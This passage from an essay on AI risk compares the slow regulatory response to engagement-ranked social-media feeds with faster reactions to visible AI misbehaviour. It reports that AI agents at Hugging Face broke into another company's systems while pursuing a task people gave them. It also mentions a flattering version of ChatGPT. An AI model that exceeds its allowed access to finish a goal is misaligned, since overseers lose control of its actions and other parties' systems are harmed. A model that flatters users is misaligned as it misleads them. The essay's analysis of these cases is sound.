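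The break-in doesn't settle whether capable systems will resist human control. Noahpinion, the newsletter of the economics writer Noah Smith, calls the agents "extremely obedient" because they went to extraordinary lengths to complete the task people had given them. Acemoglu compares frontier models to a car with an impressive engine but faulty steering and brakes, rather than a car with a mind of its own. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, a debate collected by Gans (2026), he adds that pursuing goals autonomously isn't the same as intelligence, since plants and insects do it too. But a system may be dangerous even if it doesn't want independence. If obeying one instruction leads it to ignore the limits people have set, they still have a control problem. The Hugging Face agents are some evidence for that worry, of a kind that feeds have never provided.

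### From the first alarms to binding action

If feeds were an early warning about AI, one can ask how well people responded to it.

| Year | Alarm or evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Reports describe extreme recommendations on YouTube, and Facebook's staff begin to warn of side effects | None that binds the platforms' ranking |
| 2019 | Russell's book appears, and Facebook's data scientists link angry reactions to misinformation | Facebook's staff work on remedies |
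| 2020 | Facebook's tests show that changes to ranking can reduce false content | Facebook changes the ranking of some subjects and stops rewarding angry reactions |
| 2021 | The press publishes Facebook's internal documents, and an experiment shows that people overuse their phones | Facebook expands tests of a different ranking for political posts |
| 2023 | Experiments with Meta find no notable effect on political attitudes | American states sue Meta |
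| 2026 | An experiment on X finds that its algorithm shifted opinions | Meta loses a jury trial and settles with the states, and the European Commission issues preliminary findings |

Meta's verdict and settlement in 2026 came roughly eight years after the early alarms. The European Commission hasn't yet confirmed a breach in its cases on addictive design. The wait for agreed evidence is harder to measure because it varies by harm. Good evidence of overuse was available by 2021, but findings on political effects are still mixed, and researchers still dispute how much social media harms teenagers' mental health.

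The American cases focused on protecting minors and on whether companies had been honest about the risks. The measures that bind Meta mostly concern how long children can use these systems, and eight years after the alarm about what the systems maximize, Meta can still rank its standard feed for engagement. The Commission's request that TikTok rely less on viewing time does address the objective, but it isn't binding yet.

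Some of the delay came from disagreement about what recommender systems had caused. A regulator who wanted to change how feeds ranked political content in 2023 would have had to address experiments in which a different feed left attitudes unchanged. Companies also controlled most of the data, so outsiders couldn't easily resolve the dispute. Russell complained in an interview with Pomeroy, in *The promises and perils of AI*, that we have given algorithms "a free pass for far too long".

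But the strongest evidence didn't lead to the strongest action. The largest settlement concerned teenagers' mental health, which is among the most disputed questions. Overuse by adults is better established but has led to much less action. Facebook was slow to stop rewarding angry reactions even after its own data scientists had confirmed the problem. Sympathetic victims and the available legal routes seem to have mattered at least as much as scientific agreement. American law made it easier to sue over autoplay than over the choice of posts, and parents' groups and prosecutors who disagreed about politics could agree about children. Climate change also suggests that agreement on causes isn't enough, since governments have acted slowly even though scientists settled the main question long ago.

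Agents that misbehave visibly have brought a quicker response. According to Acemoglu, the heads of several leading AI companies had joined calls to slow the pace of development within three months of the break-in at Hugging Face. He attributes these calls partly to bad publicity, and they are not binding rules. Still, it didn't take a seven-week experiment to establish that the agents had broken into another company's systems. The fault in the flattering version of ChatGPT was also easy to see, because any user could find it by typing in a terrible idea.

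The experience with feeds therefore gives most reason to worry about harms from advanced AI that are gradual, profitable and hard to trace. An eight-year delay would also be much more dangerous if capabilities improved suddenly. In his book, Russell recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in a speech on 11 September 1933. Leo Szilard read about it the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. AI may not advance so suddenly, but a society that takes most of a decade to respond to a warning is depending on gradual progress.

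### Whether an ambiguous example weakens the argument

Some people who take AI risk seriously might prefer to leave feeds out of the argument. If advocates cite feeds as proof that misaligned AI has already damaged democracy, a listener who looks up the experiments will find small effects, null results and a long dispute about harm to teenagers. She may conclude that people who warn about advanced AI exaggerate, and trust them less where their evidence is better. She may also decide that if feeds are typical of misaligned AI, society can live with it.

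The example can also mislead people who accept it. Those who conclude that the trouble with AI is greedy companies may support fines and disclosure rules but see no need for research on systems that their own developers can't control. Others may blame a badly written objective and expect engineers to fix it, when the real problem is who gets to choose the objective.

On the other hand, feeds are a familiar example. Many people find the idea of an AI turning the world into a paper clip factory too strange to take seriously, but they know what it is like to scroll for an hour longer than they meant to. They can then ask whether companies that struggled to manage a ranking formula will manage a far more capable system. That question is fair even if feeds haven't radicalized anyone and can't plan.

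The case for practising on recommenders can hold even if the evidence that they cause specific harms is weak, as Vendrov and Nixon's essay shows. Near the start, they wrote that recommenders had harmed relationships, reduced people's cognitive capacity and radicalized their politics. Shah checked the sources and found them weak. Two were news articles, and a paper on cognitive capacity attributed the effect to phones, which people also use for email. One of the two writers replied that he had come to the same view over the previous year. In October 2021 they kept the paragraph but added a note near the top of the essay saying that the evidence for specific harms was "quite weak and speculative", and that their main argument didn't strongly depend on it.
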